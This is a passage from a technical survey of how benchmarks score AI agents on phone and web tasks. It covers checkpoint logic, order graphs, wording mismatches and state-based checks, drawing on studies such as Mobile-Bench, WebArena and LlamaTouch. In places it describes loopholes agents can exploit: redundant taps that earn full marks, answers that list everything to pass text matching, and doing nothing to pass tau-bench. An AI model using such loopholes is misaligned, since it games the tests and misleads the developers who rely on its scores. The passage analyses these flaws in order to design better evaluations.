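An agent can therefore lose none, a quarter, half or all of the credit for one harmless swap. Scoring that stops at the first gap depends especially on the checks at the top of the list. Under this rule, an agent that didn't need to tap "air ticket" because a command had already opened the flight page would score 0, even if it got everything else right.

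The stricter rules also have a loophole. If the agent enters Shanghai, then Beijing, and then taps the Shanghai field again before setting the date, the history contains all four phrases in the listed order. Because of this unnecessary tap, the agent gets full marks under all four rules.

Some current tools let users choose whether order counts. Google Cloud has separate measures for exact matches, in-order matches that allow extra steps, and any-order matches. An agent that swapped the two cities would pass only the any-order measure. LangChain, which makes software for building and testing agents, has an unordered mode for tasks such as looking up both the weather and the events in a city.

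### The right value in the right field

The ticket task uses the order of the cities as a proxy for whether Beijing is the departure city and Shanghai the destination. An order test can pass an agent that reversed the two cities or fail one that got them right.

If an agent fills in the destination first but puts both cities in the right fields, every rule except set counting deducts credit, although the search is correct. If an agent types Beijing into the destination field and then Shanghai into the departure field, all four rules give it full marks because the cities appear in its history in the listed order, although it searches for flights in the opposite direction.

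The scorer needs to check pairs of field and value, such as "departure: Beijing". The history partly records these pairs, since each typing action includes an identifier for the field. But in the run that Deng and colleagues print, the departure field, the date field and the search button all have the same identifier. A field's old contents can help to identify it, but only while the application's default cities stay the same. Reading the completed form from the screen would be more reliable.

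### When only some steps have an order

Many tasks have a partial order, where some steps must come before others and the rest can happen at any time. A person creating a phone contact can enter the name or the number first, but has to enter both before saving. *AutoDroid* (2023), which presents a system for automating Android tasks, uses this example to explain that its reported completion rates may be too low because annotators usually recorded only one way to complete a task.

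Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Weakness of Large Language Model Agents*, tried to make such scoring more flexible by using the longest common subsequence. Their benchmark, AndroidArena, has one recorded solution per task. In their example, the solution is ABCDEFG, where each letter is an action, and the agent does AXYBUVWEFFFGZ. A step-by-step comparison would fail the agent from its second action onwards. The longest common subsequence is ABEFG, so five of the seven actions match, and the agent's extra actions don't affect the match.

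Their task completion ratio is the position of the last matched action in the recorded solution, divided by the solution's length. G is seventh out of seven, so the agent scores 1 rather than 5/7, even though it never did C or D. Their other measure, the task reward, takes the gaps into account but gives more weight to later actions. If each action counts half as much as the one after it, for instance, the agent gets 91% of the maximum.

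The results suggest that the completion ratio can mislead. When an agent running on GPT-4 went from single-application to two-application tasks, its success rate fell from 75.9% to 57.1% and its task reward fell from 0.50 to 0.42, but its completion ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.75. The rise may be chance, since there were only 22 two-application tasks, though a measure that ignores gaps could easily produce it.

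The longest common subsequence ignores extra actions but still requires the expected order, so in the contact example, an agent that enters the number before the name still loses credit for one of them.

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, let the test-writer state exactly which steps have an order. One of their tasks is to send a text message from a phone whose cellular service is off. It has four milestones:

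1. The phone's settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts correctly, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent issues the correct command to send a message, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains the right message, after milestone 3.

These conditions form a directed acyclic graph. Each arrow runs from one milestone to another that must come later, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. This graph allows two of the 24 possible orders of the four milestones.

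To score a run, the program first rates how closely each milestone matches each turn, from 0 to 1. A setting has to match exactly, while the wording of a message can match in part. The program then averages the ratings for every assignment of milestones to turns that follows the arrows, and the highest average is the score. An agent that turned on the service and found the contact but then ran out of turns would get 2/4.

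Lu and colleagues also define minefields, which are events that must not happen. In one task, the agent needs the current time but has no way to find it. The agent should say that it can't do the task. If it makes up a time and calculates with it, its whole score becomes 0. Mobile-Bench has no equivalent, so an agent can't lose credit for a harmful extra action.

A graph for the ticket task would have arrows from opening the flight page to entering each of the two cities and the date, and from each of those steps to the search button. The agent could then enter the cities and the date in any order without losing credit.

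### Credit that depends on earlier steps

A graph can also show which steps have value only if other steps succeed. In the air-ticket run, the agent tapped "search" after failing to set the date. If the search were a seventh checkpoint, simple counting would give the run 6/7, or 0.86. But a search for the wrong day has little value, and a scorer that required the cities and the date to be correct first would give 5/7, or 0.71.

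Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WEAVE*, call the undeserved part "phantom credit". Their programming tasks combine several related changes to a piece of software, each with its own tests. A later change may pass its tests although an earlier one that it relies on is incomplete. Their measure, Graph Credit, limits what the later change can earn:

credit for a change = the smallest of (the share of its own tests passed, the credit for each change it directly depends on)

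The score is the average credit over all changes. Suppose three changes form a chain, and the agent passes half the tests for the first and all the tests for the other two. Counting each change separately gives an average of 0.83. Graph Credit limits the credit for each to 0.5, so the score is 0.5.

*Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to research questions that require an average of 12.1 intermediate conclusions. A conclusion earns credit only if it and everything it depends on are correct. One question begins with a picture of an iPhone and leads through its titanium frame to an aircraft, a museum and eventually the Smithsonian Institution. An agent that mistakes the phone for a Samsung earns no credit for later guessing the Smithsonian correctly. *Interlock* achieves the same effect by multiplying each criterion's score of 0 or 1 by the scores of the criteria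 it depends on.

Dependency scoring is better than simple counting at measuring how much sound work an agent did, but mistakes in the checks distort the score more. The longest chain of dependent conclusions in the *Mr.LHDR* questions averages 10.4 steps, and if the scorer wrongly rejects the first conclusion, the agent loses credit for everything after it. An unnecessary arrow has a similar effect. A test-writer should therefore use reliable checks for the early steps and report the simple count alongside the dependency score, as Guo and colleagues do.

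### Tasks with several routes

A checklist works when all sensible routes to completing the task share the same key steps. Otherwise, the benchmark can store the routes themselves, as two recent designs do in different ways.

*MobiFlow* stores its merged recordings as a graph of screens connected by actions. If two recordings reach screens with the same label, they become one screen in the graph, and any action that was valid on either becomes valid on both. This keeps the graph manageable. An average application screen has 55.8 elements that a user could operate, but only about 1.7 matter for a given task. Over eight steps, 55.8 choices per screen would give roughly 94 trillion possible routes, while 1.7 would give about 70.

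The graph lets evaluators measure progress as distance. If the shortest route from start to finish takes eight actions and the agent gets within two actions of the finish, it has completed 75% of the task. (The published formula is reversed, giving 1 at the start and 0 at the finish.) Agents that end up equally close to the finish get the same credit, whichever route they take.

Completion rate and success rate can rank agents differently. On the basic tasks, GUI-Owl had a completion rate of 77.9% and a success rate of 55.7%, while UI-TARS-1.5 had 76.3% and 60.4%. *MobiFlow* also reports a "coverage rate", the share of the graph's screens that the agent visited, which is different from checkpoint coverage. An agent that takes one efficient route will miss most of the other screens, and no tested agent had a coverage rate above 38% on the basic tasks.

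MobiBench has one default route but accepts several actions at each step. If the agent picks any of them, Im and colleagues mark the step correct and show the agent the next screen on the default route, even if its action would have led elsewhere. They also edit the agent's history to match that route. One wrong action fails the task. In Mobile-Bench's terms, each step is an any-of check and the whole run is an all-required check.

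This is much less work than recording every route, which would have taken an estimated 6,533 screens for a set of AndroidWorld tasks instead of 991. The results agreed with human judgments 94.7% of the time, compared with 50.2% for a single recorded path.

That overall figure doesn't show a problem with crowded screens. On the 16 most complex tasks, the agent's success rate was 47.9% under MobiBench but 17.4% according to human judges who watched it on a live device. Im and colleagues explain that the default route is usually the shortest. If an agent chooses a valid but longer route, MobiBench puts it back on the short one at the next step, so the agent never has to complete the harder route. The method also can't show whether an agent would recover from a mistake, because the first mistake ends the run.

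The all-required rule is also strict. An agent running on GPT-4.1 in its best configuration chose a valid action 81% of the time but completed only 43% of the tasks. A developer needs both figures to tell whether the agent was generally weak or usually made one mistake per task.

### Choosing the logic

The right logic for a group of checks depends on what a missing or misplaced item would mean for the user:

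- **Any-of** is right when one item makes the others unnecessary, as with the two travel applications.
- **All-required** is right when the items are useless separately. A flight search needs both cities and the date, so a test-writer might combine the three in one check for a correct search.
- **Item-by-item counting without order** is right when each item is progress in itself and the agent can do them in any order. It is also the safest choice when the test-writer isn't sure.
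- **A fixed order** is right when an earlier step makes a later one possible, or when the order is itself part of the requirement. *QUEST* (2026), which describes how to generate research tasks, gives the example of identifying a paper and then finding information about its last author. ADK, Google's kit for building agents, recommends matching commands against an expected list for workflows that require specific commands in a specific order.
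- **A dependency graph** is right when only some steps have an order, or when a later step is worthless without an earlier one.

For the ticket task, this means using an any-of check for the travel application and giving separate credit for each city and the date, which can be entered in any order. The search should earn credit only if all three are correct. An agent that enters both cities but fails to set the date would then score 3/5, and one that enters everything correctly would score 5/5 whichever city it entered first.

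## Why a change of wording changes the score

All of these scoring rules assume that the program can tell whether an item is in the action history. For a key phrase, the program compares characters, but the same meaning, such as a flight on 12 December, can be written in many ways. Two agents can therefore do the same thing and get different scores because one of them, or the application it used, worded it differently. A correct action that loses credit this way is a false rejection. A false acceptance occurs when the right characters appear in the history although the agent didn't do the right thing.

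### Who chose the words

The text in an action history comes from software developers, interface designers and the model, and the risk of a mismatch rises in that order.

Package names and commands vary least because developers fix them in the program itself. The audio application Himalaya also goes by its Chinese name, Ximalaya, but its package name is com.ximalaya.ting.android whichever name the agent uses. But even identifiers can have two spellings. The check that Deng and colleagues print for Himalaya's main screen contains "android.host", while the command that the agent successfully sent contains "android/.host". A literal search would find no match because of the slash, and the agent would get no credit. The researchers mention regularizing the checks and histories before comparing them, which may handle such cases, but they don't give the rules.

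Commands can also contain values that the model fills in. For example, an agent that wrote "Shanghai" in Chinese characters in the route-planner command in test case 3 would presumably get the same route but fail the check.

Interface designers choose button labels, so all agents see the same label on the same version of an application, but the label may differ in a rival application, a later version or another language setting. Some buttons have no text. In the Himalaya run, the agent tapped a tab that it called the "my" button in its notes, but the history contains only the tab's internal identifier, tab_myspace_and_listen. A check for "my" would pass here only because "myspace" starts with those letters.

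An agent's search queries and final message to the user vary most in wording because the model chooses the words. In the same run, the model calls one list "Playback History" in its plan and "play history" in a later note, while the button for it is labeled "history". If the expected phrase doesn't match a button's label, every agent that taps the button loses points. A mismatch with typed text penalizes only the agents whose wording differs from the test-writer's, so it can change which agent scores highest.

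### One phrase, two errors

Test case 3, the flight booking, has "flight" as its first key phrase. The printed run in Ctrip is for test case 17, the air-ticket search, but the two tasks are similar enough that the run shows what would happen if a scorer looked for "flight" in Ctrip.

Suppose an agent opens Ctrip by tapping its icon, taps "air ticket" and enters the cities and the date correctly. Its history doesn't contain the word "flight", so it loses the credit, which is a false rejection.

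A second agent sends the command that opens the flight-search page, then looks at trains instead. The command ends in ctrip.android.view.flight.FlightSearchActivity, so the scorer finds "flight" in a successful action and gives credit. This is a false acceptance because the agent never tapped or typed the word. If the task also has an API check for that command, the agent gets credit twice for one action.

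The result is the same whether or not the search ignores capital letters. The text search in Inspect, an evaluation tool from UK AISI (the UK's AI Security Institute), ignores them by default and would find "flight" twice in the command. A case-sensitive search would still find it once. Searching only the text that agents tap or type would fix the false acceptance but not the false rejection, while adding "air ticket" as an alternative would fix only the false rejection.

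The history can also cause false passes, because when an agent replaces the contents of a field, the entry includes both the old and new contents. In the printed run, the agent replaced "Chengdu" with "Beijing" and "Chongqing" with "Shanghai". If the user had wanted to fly from Chengdu to Chongqing, this run would pass the checks for both cities, even though the agent had removed both from the search. A scorer can avoid this by reading only the new value from each typing action, but it would then give no credit to an agent that correctly left a default city in place.

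### Dates, numbers and parts of words

Ctrip's date field shows "January 25th" in the printed run, so the phrase "December 12th" at least follows the application's format. An agent might also write "12 December", "Dec 12" or "12/12". A program can convert all of these to one standard form before comparing them, but it needs the local convention, because 3/4 is in March for some users and in April for others. To convert "next Friday", it also needs the date of the run.

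Numbers have the same problem. A walking time of "2h58min" can also be written as "2 hours 58 minutes", "2:58" or "178 minutes". *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, has a separate function for numbers that recognizes forms such as "57.7 million" and "thirteen" and then requires the values to be equal, unless the task allows a margin. For other text, the scorer first removes differences in capitals, accents, dashes, quotation marks, spacing and formatting marks. This step, called normalization, is an easy way to prevent many false rejections.

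Short phrases can also match parts of longer ones. A plain search for "10" matches "100", and one for "December 1" matches "December 12th". *TimeWarp* therefore accepts a match only if it starts and ends at the edge of a word. This rule would not fix the flight example, because the dots on either side of "flight" in the command count as word edges. It also needs adapting for Chinese, which has no spaces between words.

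Translation causes mismatches that normalizing capitals and spacing can't fix. The usual Chinese label for a flight-booking button, 机票, can become "air ticket", "plane ticket" or "flights" in English. If one person translates the checks and another the interface, they may easily choose different ones. A city may also appear as an airport code, such as PEK for Beijing's main airport. To match these variants, the scorer needs either a list of equivalents or a method that compares meanings, such as embeddings or an LLM judge.

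### Lists of synonyms

Mobile-Bench uses lists to handle differences in wording. Deng and colleagues say they use three kinds of logic because model output is unstable and tends to substitute synonyms. Of the three, the any-of check deals with synonyms directly. With "flight" | "air ticket", the first agent above would get credit.

A list works only if the test-writer thinks of the right alternatives beforehand. For a button, the test-writer can open the application and read the label. Typed text is much harder to anticipate. The day in "12 December" can be "12", "12th" or "twelfth", and the month can be "December", "Dec" or "12". With two possible orders, that gives up to 18 combinations, not counting different separators or the year.

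Longer lists can also accept too much. The Himalaya task accepts "Playing history" | "history". If the scorer ignores surrounding text, the first phrase is redundant, because anything that contains it also contains the second. The more general "history" matches more correct runs, but it would also match if the agent tapped "search history" or "purchase history".

### How small errors add up

The effect of a wording error depends on the logic of the check. Suppose a task has four key phrases, an agent does everything right, and the scorer recognizes each phrase 90% of the time, independently of the others.

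With a sequential check, the expected score is 0.90. With a conjunctive check, the scorer has to recognize all four phrases, which happens in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of runs, so about a third of perfect runs score 0. The sequential check misses the same phrases but gives partial credit, so 66% of runs get full marks, 29% get 0.75 and the rest get less. If it also required the right order and stopped at the first gap, the average would fall to 0.77.

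A disjunctive check can instead give credit that the agent didn't earn. If each alternative independently has a 2% chance of appearing in the history by accident, a list of five will give credit to an agent that did none of them 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵). The table applies the same two error rates to lists of different lengths.

| Number of phrases | Average sequential score of a correct run | Correct runs that pass an all-required check | Wrong runs that pass an any-of check |
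|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 81% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 66% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 59% | 9.6% |
| 8 | 0.90 | 43% | 14.9% |

The misses are unlikely to be independent. An agent that types in Chinese, for example, may miss every English phrase at once. If misses always came together, the four-phrase conjunctive check would pass 90% of correct runs, but if they never did, it would pass only 60%. The sequential score, which counts phrases one by one, averages 0.90 in either case, so it is the safer choice when a test-writer doubts the wording.

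The logics can also offset each other's errors. A test writer can give each phrase a short list of synonyms and require all the phrases. If the synonyms raise recognition of each phrase from 90% to 98%, the four-phrase conjunctive check passes 92% of correct runs instead of 66%. An accidental match on one phrase does little harm, because to pass, a wrong run would need an accidental match on every phrase it missed.

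### How WebArena compares text

The 90% and 2% in these calculations are illustrative. The best evidence on real error rates comes from agents that use websites. It mostly covers final answers and rule-based scoring in general, including checks of web addresses and page contents, so it is only indirect evidence about key phrases.

Much of it involves WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum and other websites. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, define three ways to compare an agent's answer with the reference answer:

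- **Exact match** gives credit only if the two are identical. One task asks which customer has cancelled the most orders, and the answer must be "Samantha Jones". "The customer is Samantha Jones" would not do.
- **Must-include** gives credit if the answer contains the reference text. For a task that asks for a customer's name and email address, the answer has to contain both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com", in any sentence.
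- **Fuzzy match** has a language model, originally GPT-4, decide whether the two mean the same. It suits answers such as walking and driving times, which have many possible forms.

The first two functions also apply to web pages. When the user wants to ask a forum whether they need a car in New York, the scorer checks the latest post for "a car in NYC". The post "Is a car necessary in NYC?" has the right meaning but fails because it doesn't contain that exact phrase. This is WebArena's closest equivalent to a key-phrase check, since the model chose the words and typed them into an application.

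*WebChoreArena* (2025) uses the same websites for more laborious tasks. According to the software documentation for OpenJarvis' *webchorearena_scorer*, the scorer's must-include function accepts alternatives, much like Mobile-Bench's any-of lists. The scorer multiplies the results for the answer, the web address and the page contents, so a false rejection in any of them reduces the score for the whole task to 0.

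Some published WebArena scores don't come from the original rules. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents a computer-use agent, used a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges on the final output. Two published scores may therefore differ partly because the evaluators compared the text differently.

### Answers that pass by accident

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten benchmarks. For exact matching, the checklist covers whether the scorer allows for equivalent expressions and superfluous words. For must-include matching, it also covers negation, guessing and answers that list every possibility. If the right answer is Samantha Jones, a simple must-include check would accept both "It is not Samantha Jones" and a list of all the shop's customers, because both contain her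 name.

They found flaws in all three of WebArena's matching functions. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, must-include matching rewards an agent that copies out everything on the site, and fuzzy matching relies on a language model that makes mistakes. They estimate that WebArena overstates performance by 1.4% to 5.2%.

In one example, a user asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. The agent answered 53 minutes, 45 for the walk and 8 for the drive, and the language model judge accepted it. A plain search for "63" would have rejected this wrong answer, but it would also have rejected the correct answer "one hour and three minutes". Replacing string matching with a judge therefore removes some errors and introduces others.

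In a test on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because many of them are impossible requests where the right response is to change nothing. An agent that printed the whole database passed 40%. On the retail tasks, the figures were 6.0% and 9.6%. Exploiting the text search by listing everything therefore added only 2 to 4 percentage points. The larger flaw, that an agent could pass by doing nothing, was unrelated to wording.

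Zhu and colleagues also note that a rejection is fair if the user specified a format and the agent ignored it. Their assessment table gives WebArena credit for handling equivalent expressions because it expects answers in a standard format, which is hard to reconcile with their own diagnosis. The credit is reasonable only where the agent knows the format. *WebArena Verified*, a revision based on an audit of all 812 tasks, makes the format explicit by requiring a structured answer. It also replaces must-include matching with comparisons suited to the type of data. ServiceNow, which hosts its documentation, says these comparisons also replace the language-model judge.

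### Correct answers that fail

False rejections seem to be the bigger problem. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by agents based on four models across five web benchmarks. Six experts marked each run as a success or a failure. A second expert also marked one agent's WebArena runs and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them, so the labels are good but not perfect.

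The benchmarks' own rules passed 55.9% of the runs that experts judged successful (recall), and experts judged 83.8% of the runs the rules passed to be successful (precision). For every 100 runs that succeeded according to the experts, the rules passed about 56, along with about 11 failures. That makes 67 passes in total, so the reported success rate would be about two-thirds of the experts' figure.

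In one rejected run, the user asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine, and the agent replied in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland was Acadia National Park. The rule required an exact match with "Acadia National Park", so the task failed. Lù and colleagues don't say how many of the 44 rejections came from wording like this, so we can't assume they all did.

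On WebArena, the size of the error varied a great deal between agents. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Model behind the agent | Success rate, experts | Success rate, rules | Rules divided by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 0.82 |

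Qwen2.5-VL scores higher than GPT-4o under the rules, but 9 points lower according to the experts. Multiplying all four scores by the same number would not correct them, because their order would still be wrong. The reversal is based on few tasks. The percentages fit 78 tasks per agent, which would mean that Qwen2.5-VL succeeded on 23 and GPT-4o on 20 under the rules, compared with 26 and 33 according to the experts. Some models may answer in longer sentences than others, but this is a guess.

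Going by the same percentages, the rules appear to have passed 81 of the four agents' WebArena runs, 17 of them wrongly, and failed 229, 55 of them wrongly. WebArena therefore had the false acceptances that Zhu and colleagues describe, but also about three times as many false rejections.

### Is it still a problem with newer models?

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but two audits are from 2026. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. Two language models judged every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those where the models disagreed. Five of 23 WebArena failures were correct answers that string matching had rejected. One was a list of five book recommendations from a forum.

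Five out of 23 is 22%, close to the 24% (55 out of 229) implied by the AgentRewardBench figures. But Dong and colleagues took their web runs from AgentRewardBench, so the agreement shows that different judges reach similar conclusions about the same collection of runs, not that newer agents have the same problem. With only 23 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 42%.

The audit's comparison of benchmarks helps to separate wording from other causes of false rejections. On OSWorld, which checks the final state of a desktop computer, 8 of 57 failures were valid solutions that the checks had missed, and fixing the wording would not have helped. On WorkArena, which checks database records, the audit found no false rejections among 24 failures.

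*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.5, on 165 tasks selected from WebArena. The agent ran in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without a written guide to the procedure. In all four, it had a memory aid that tracked its progress. People then reviewed every run that the automatic scorer had marked as failed.

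| Setting | Successes before review | Successes after review | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, no guide | 49 | 58 | 5.5 |
| 15 steps, guide | 49 | 61 | 7.3 |
| 25 steps, no guide | 43 | 57 | 8.5 |
| 25 steps, guide | 51 | 63 | 7.3 |

The reviewers found 47 successes that had been scored as failures, though some may be the same task in different settings. In each setting, these made up 16% to 25% of the real successes. They also made up 8% to 11% of all recorded failures, less than half the rate for the older WebArena runs. Newer models may follow answer formats better, but the tasks and the reviewers' standards also differed, so the comparison can't show that the problem is shrinking.

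Scoring errors of this size can mislead a developer. In the original scores, the agent without the guide appeared to do worse when given ten extra steps, succeeding on 43 tasks instead of 49. After review, the difference was one task, so almost all of the apparent harm came from scoring errors. The original scores also showed no benefit from the guide at 15 steps, while the corrected scores show a gain of three tasks. Each task was run only once, so neither corrected difference is large enough to mean much.

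Wording explains only some of the 47 cases. Gan and colleagues accepted equivalent answer formats, harmless extra text and a different order when the user hadn't specified one. They also corrected runs where the agent had made the right change to a website but the final rule had missed it, and they mention valid results followed by an unsuitable closing action. In one run, the agent worked out that a drive would take about 3 hours and 24 minutes but put its final action in an invalid format, which accepting synonyms would not have fixed. Gan and colleagues don't give a count for each cause, so 47 is an upper limit for wording failures.

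Like Dong and colleagues, the reviewers checked only failed runs, so neither audit could find false acceptances. Corrections could therefore only raise the scores, even though some of the original passes may have been wrong.

### From final answers to key phrases

None of these studies rescored correct runs after changing only their wording, and Deng and colleagues report no such test for Mobile-Bench. The web results show that rule-based scorers often reject correct work, partly because of its wording, but the results don't include an error rate for key-phrase checks.

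That rate could be higher or lower. Key-phrase checks should produce fewer false rejections, because many key phrases match button labels or city names, which vary less than the free text of a final answer. But a key-phrase scorer searches a whole history, including internal identifiers and the old contents of fields, so it has more opportunities for accidental matches than a scorer that checks one sentence.

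A test-writer can measure both errors without rerunning an agent. First, they take histories that people have confirmed as correct and replace only the typed text with equivalents, such as another date format or a translated city name. The actions still mean the same, so any fall in the score is a false rejection. Then they put in wrong values that share characters with the right ones, such as "December 12th" where the task requires "December 1". Any credit the changed entry still earns for the date is a false acceptance.

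## Choosing checks that depend less on wording

If a key-phrase check rejects too much correct work, the test-writer can either make the text comparison more tolerant or stop relying on the text in the action history. The options, roughly in order of increasing effort and expense, are normalizing text, longer synonym lists, embedding similarity, state checks and LLM judges. A state check takes a lot of work to write and almost none to run, whereas a judge is quick to set up but costs money on every run, and someone has to measure how often it is wrong.

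### Normalizing text and extending synonym lists

Normalization works best for answers that have a definite value, and it should remove only differences the user wouldn't care about. Milsom (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, describes scorers for office tasks such as preparing a client's tax summary. The scorers strip currency signs, commas and spaces from the source figures, recalculate the correct totals and accept a tiny rounding difference. When they compare tables, they ignore row order unless the task specifies one. A character-by-character comparison would fail many correct tables over such differences. The scorers still require two decimal places where the instructions ask for them.

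Synonym lists improve when test-writers draw on real runs as well as their own guesses. *MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese applications. For each task, people and an agent produce at least five sample runs. Experts then compare the scorer's results with their own judgments and revise the conditions where the two differ. One revised condition accepts a button labeled either "Avatar" or "Change Avatar".

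Five runs will reveal a common problem but can easily miss a rarer one. If a condition wrongly rejects one correct run in five, the chance that five correct runs all pass is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With 20 correct runs, it is about 1%.

Both methods need few resources to run, and anyone can see why a phrase did or didn't match. They work well for dates, amounts and button labels, but no list can cover everything an agent might type into a search box.

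### Comparing meanings with embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists item by item and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. A score of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and the scorer accepts any pair that scores above a chosen threshold.

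This method suits text that can vary without changing the result. For example, searching an application store for "Excel" or "Microsoft Excel" brings up the same program, and nobody has to list both phrases beforehand.

Embedding similarity is a poor choice for checking exact values. "Flights from Beijing to Shanghai" and "flights from Shanghai to Beijing" share the same words and subject, so their embeddings are likely to be close even though one is wrong. Embeddings of "12 December" and "13 December" are likely to be close too. Raising the similarity threshold helps only if wrong texts score lower than acceptable paraphrases, so a test-writer should try the threshold on right and wrong examples from the actual tasks before relying on it.

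### LlamaTouch: matching screens instead of actions

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *LlamaTouch*, combined embeddings with exact matching. Their scorer looks mainly at the screens a run passed through, not at what the agent tapped or typed. It works as follows:

1. A person performs the task once, while software records each screen as an image and as a text outline of its elements.
2. Annotators mark the essential states, which are the things that any successful run should bring about, and choose how the scorer should match each one.
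3. The agent attempts the task on a live phone or emulator, and the software records its screens in the same way.
4. The scorer takes the essential states in order and looks for a screen that matches each one. It compares the screens' activity names, which are Android's internal names for parts of an application. If the name isn't specific enough, it also compares embeddings of the two outlines and requires a cosine similarity above 0.85.
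5. On a matching screen, it looks for the element that the annotators marked.
6. The run passes only if the scorer finds every essential state in sequence.

One task is to empty the shopping cart on Best Buy's website. The annotators marked the text "Your cart is empty" for exact matching, along with a second text that identifies the page as the cart. They could also choose fuzzy matching for a text box, require that an element be absent, check whether an application was installed, or require a particular tap or typed text.

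In Mobile-Bench's terms, each task has one all-required check with a fixed order. The 496 tasks have 1,379 essential states, an average of 2.8 per task. Only 99 of these concern the agent's actions, and only one concerns typed text, so the method uses almost no key-phrase checks.

Checking screens instead of actions avoided most false rejections when Zhang and colleagues tested four agents from 2023 and 2024. They used human verdicts as the truth, and people judged 121 of nearly 2,000 runs successful. LlamaTouch, which checks screens, recognized 79% of the successes, averaged over the four agents. Comparing the agent's actions with a recorded solution step by step recognized none of them, and subsequence matching, which allows extra actions, recognized only one.

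However, the scorer also accepted many failures. The published percentages make it possible to work out how many, for example for AppAgent, an agent running on GPT-4V:

- People found 33 successes, which was 6.67% of the runs, so there were 33 / 0.0667 = 495 runs.
- LlamaTouch accepted 10.91% of the 495 runs, which is 54.
- It recognized 93.94% of the 33 successes, which is 31.
- The other 54 − 31 = 23 accepted runs were failures.

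The scorer also missed two successes, so it made 25 errors in 495 runs, or 5.05%. This agrees with the published accuracy of 94.95%. The same calculation for all four agents gives:

| Agent | Successes according to people | Runs accepted | Accepted runs that succeeded | Accepted runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoUI | 9 | 22 | 7 | 15 |
| AutoDroid | 69 | 73 | 51 | 22 |
| AppAgent | 33 | 54 | 31 | 23 |
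| CoCo-Agent | 10 | 22 | 7 | 15 |
| All | 121 | 171 | 96 | 75 |

About 44% of the accepted runs had failed. The ranking of the four agents was nearly right, but the gaps in their completion rates were wrong. AppAgent appeared to complete about three-quarters as many tasks as AutoDroid, but it actually completed fewer than half as many.

The average accuracy of 95% does not show this because the agents nearly always failed, so a scorer that rejected every run would have been right 94% of the time.

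A scorer like this can also overstate the success rate of weak agents and understate that of strong ones. LlamaTouch accepted only about 4% of the failed runs, but failures were so common that they made up nearly half of the runs it accepted. If an agent succeeded half the time and the scorer's two error rates stayed the same, only about 5% of the accepted runs would be failures. The scorer would still miss 21% of the successes, so it would report a success rate of about 42% instead of 50%. With these error rates, the reported figure is too high for agents that succeed less than about 16% of the time and too low for better ones. Stronger agents may fail in ways that are harder to detect, though.

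### What happened without exact or fuzzy matching

Zhang and colleagues also scored the runs with parts of the method switched off. Accuracy fell from 95% to 19% without exact matching, but only to 93% without fuzzy matching. The comparison is uneven, so these results may overstate how much accuracy depends on exact matching.

Exact conditions made up 94% of the essential states. Fuzzy conditions appeared in at most 75 of the 496 tasks, so deleting the exact ones left at least 85% of tasks with nothing to check. Any run of a task with no conditions passes automatically, which explains why the scorer then accepted 87% of all runs. The result shows that the conditions were necessary, but it doesn't show that exact comparison is better than fuzzy.

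Deleting the fuzzy conditions raised the share of accepted runs from 8.7% to 10.5%, or about 37 more runs. Judging by the change in accuracy, about 35 of these were failures, so the few fuzzy conditions were useful for catching failures. Testing whether they also prevented false rejections would require replacing each one with an exact condition and counting the correct runs lost.

With only one kind of exact condition switched on, accuracy reached 82% for activity names and 88% for exact matches of screen elements. Accuracy was higher with both, because the activity name shows where the agent is and the element shows what it has done there.

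A state marked as essential can still depend on the route the agent takes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a task to delete YouTube, where an annotator might mark a tap on "Uninstall" as essential. If YouTube was never installed, the phone is already in the state the user wanted, but the agent can't make the required tap.

### Checking the application's state

A state check tests the condition of the device or application directly. To check whether an agent set an alarm for half past seven, the scorer can look for an alarm at that time in the clock application's records. The result doesn't depend on whether the agent tapped through the screens or sent a command, or on what it called the alarm in its notes.

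This makes state checks the natural choice for tasks that leave a lasting change, but they don't suit every task. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MobilePA-Bench*, therefore choose a checker for each of their 1,705 tasks before any agent attempts it. The tasks run on a simulated phone with 212 commands, and there are three kinds of checker:

- The tool-call checker is for tasks that require definite operations. It checks the names and order of the commands and the normalized values they contain. It also rejects extra commands that have relevant side effects.
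- The state-change checker is for tasks that an agent can complete in several ways. It compares the database before and after the run, and the difference has to match the expected one. An agent that sets the right alarm but deletes another one fails.
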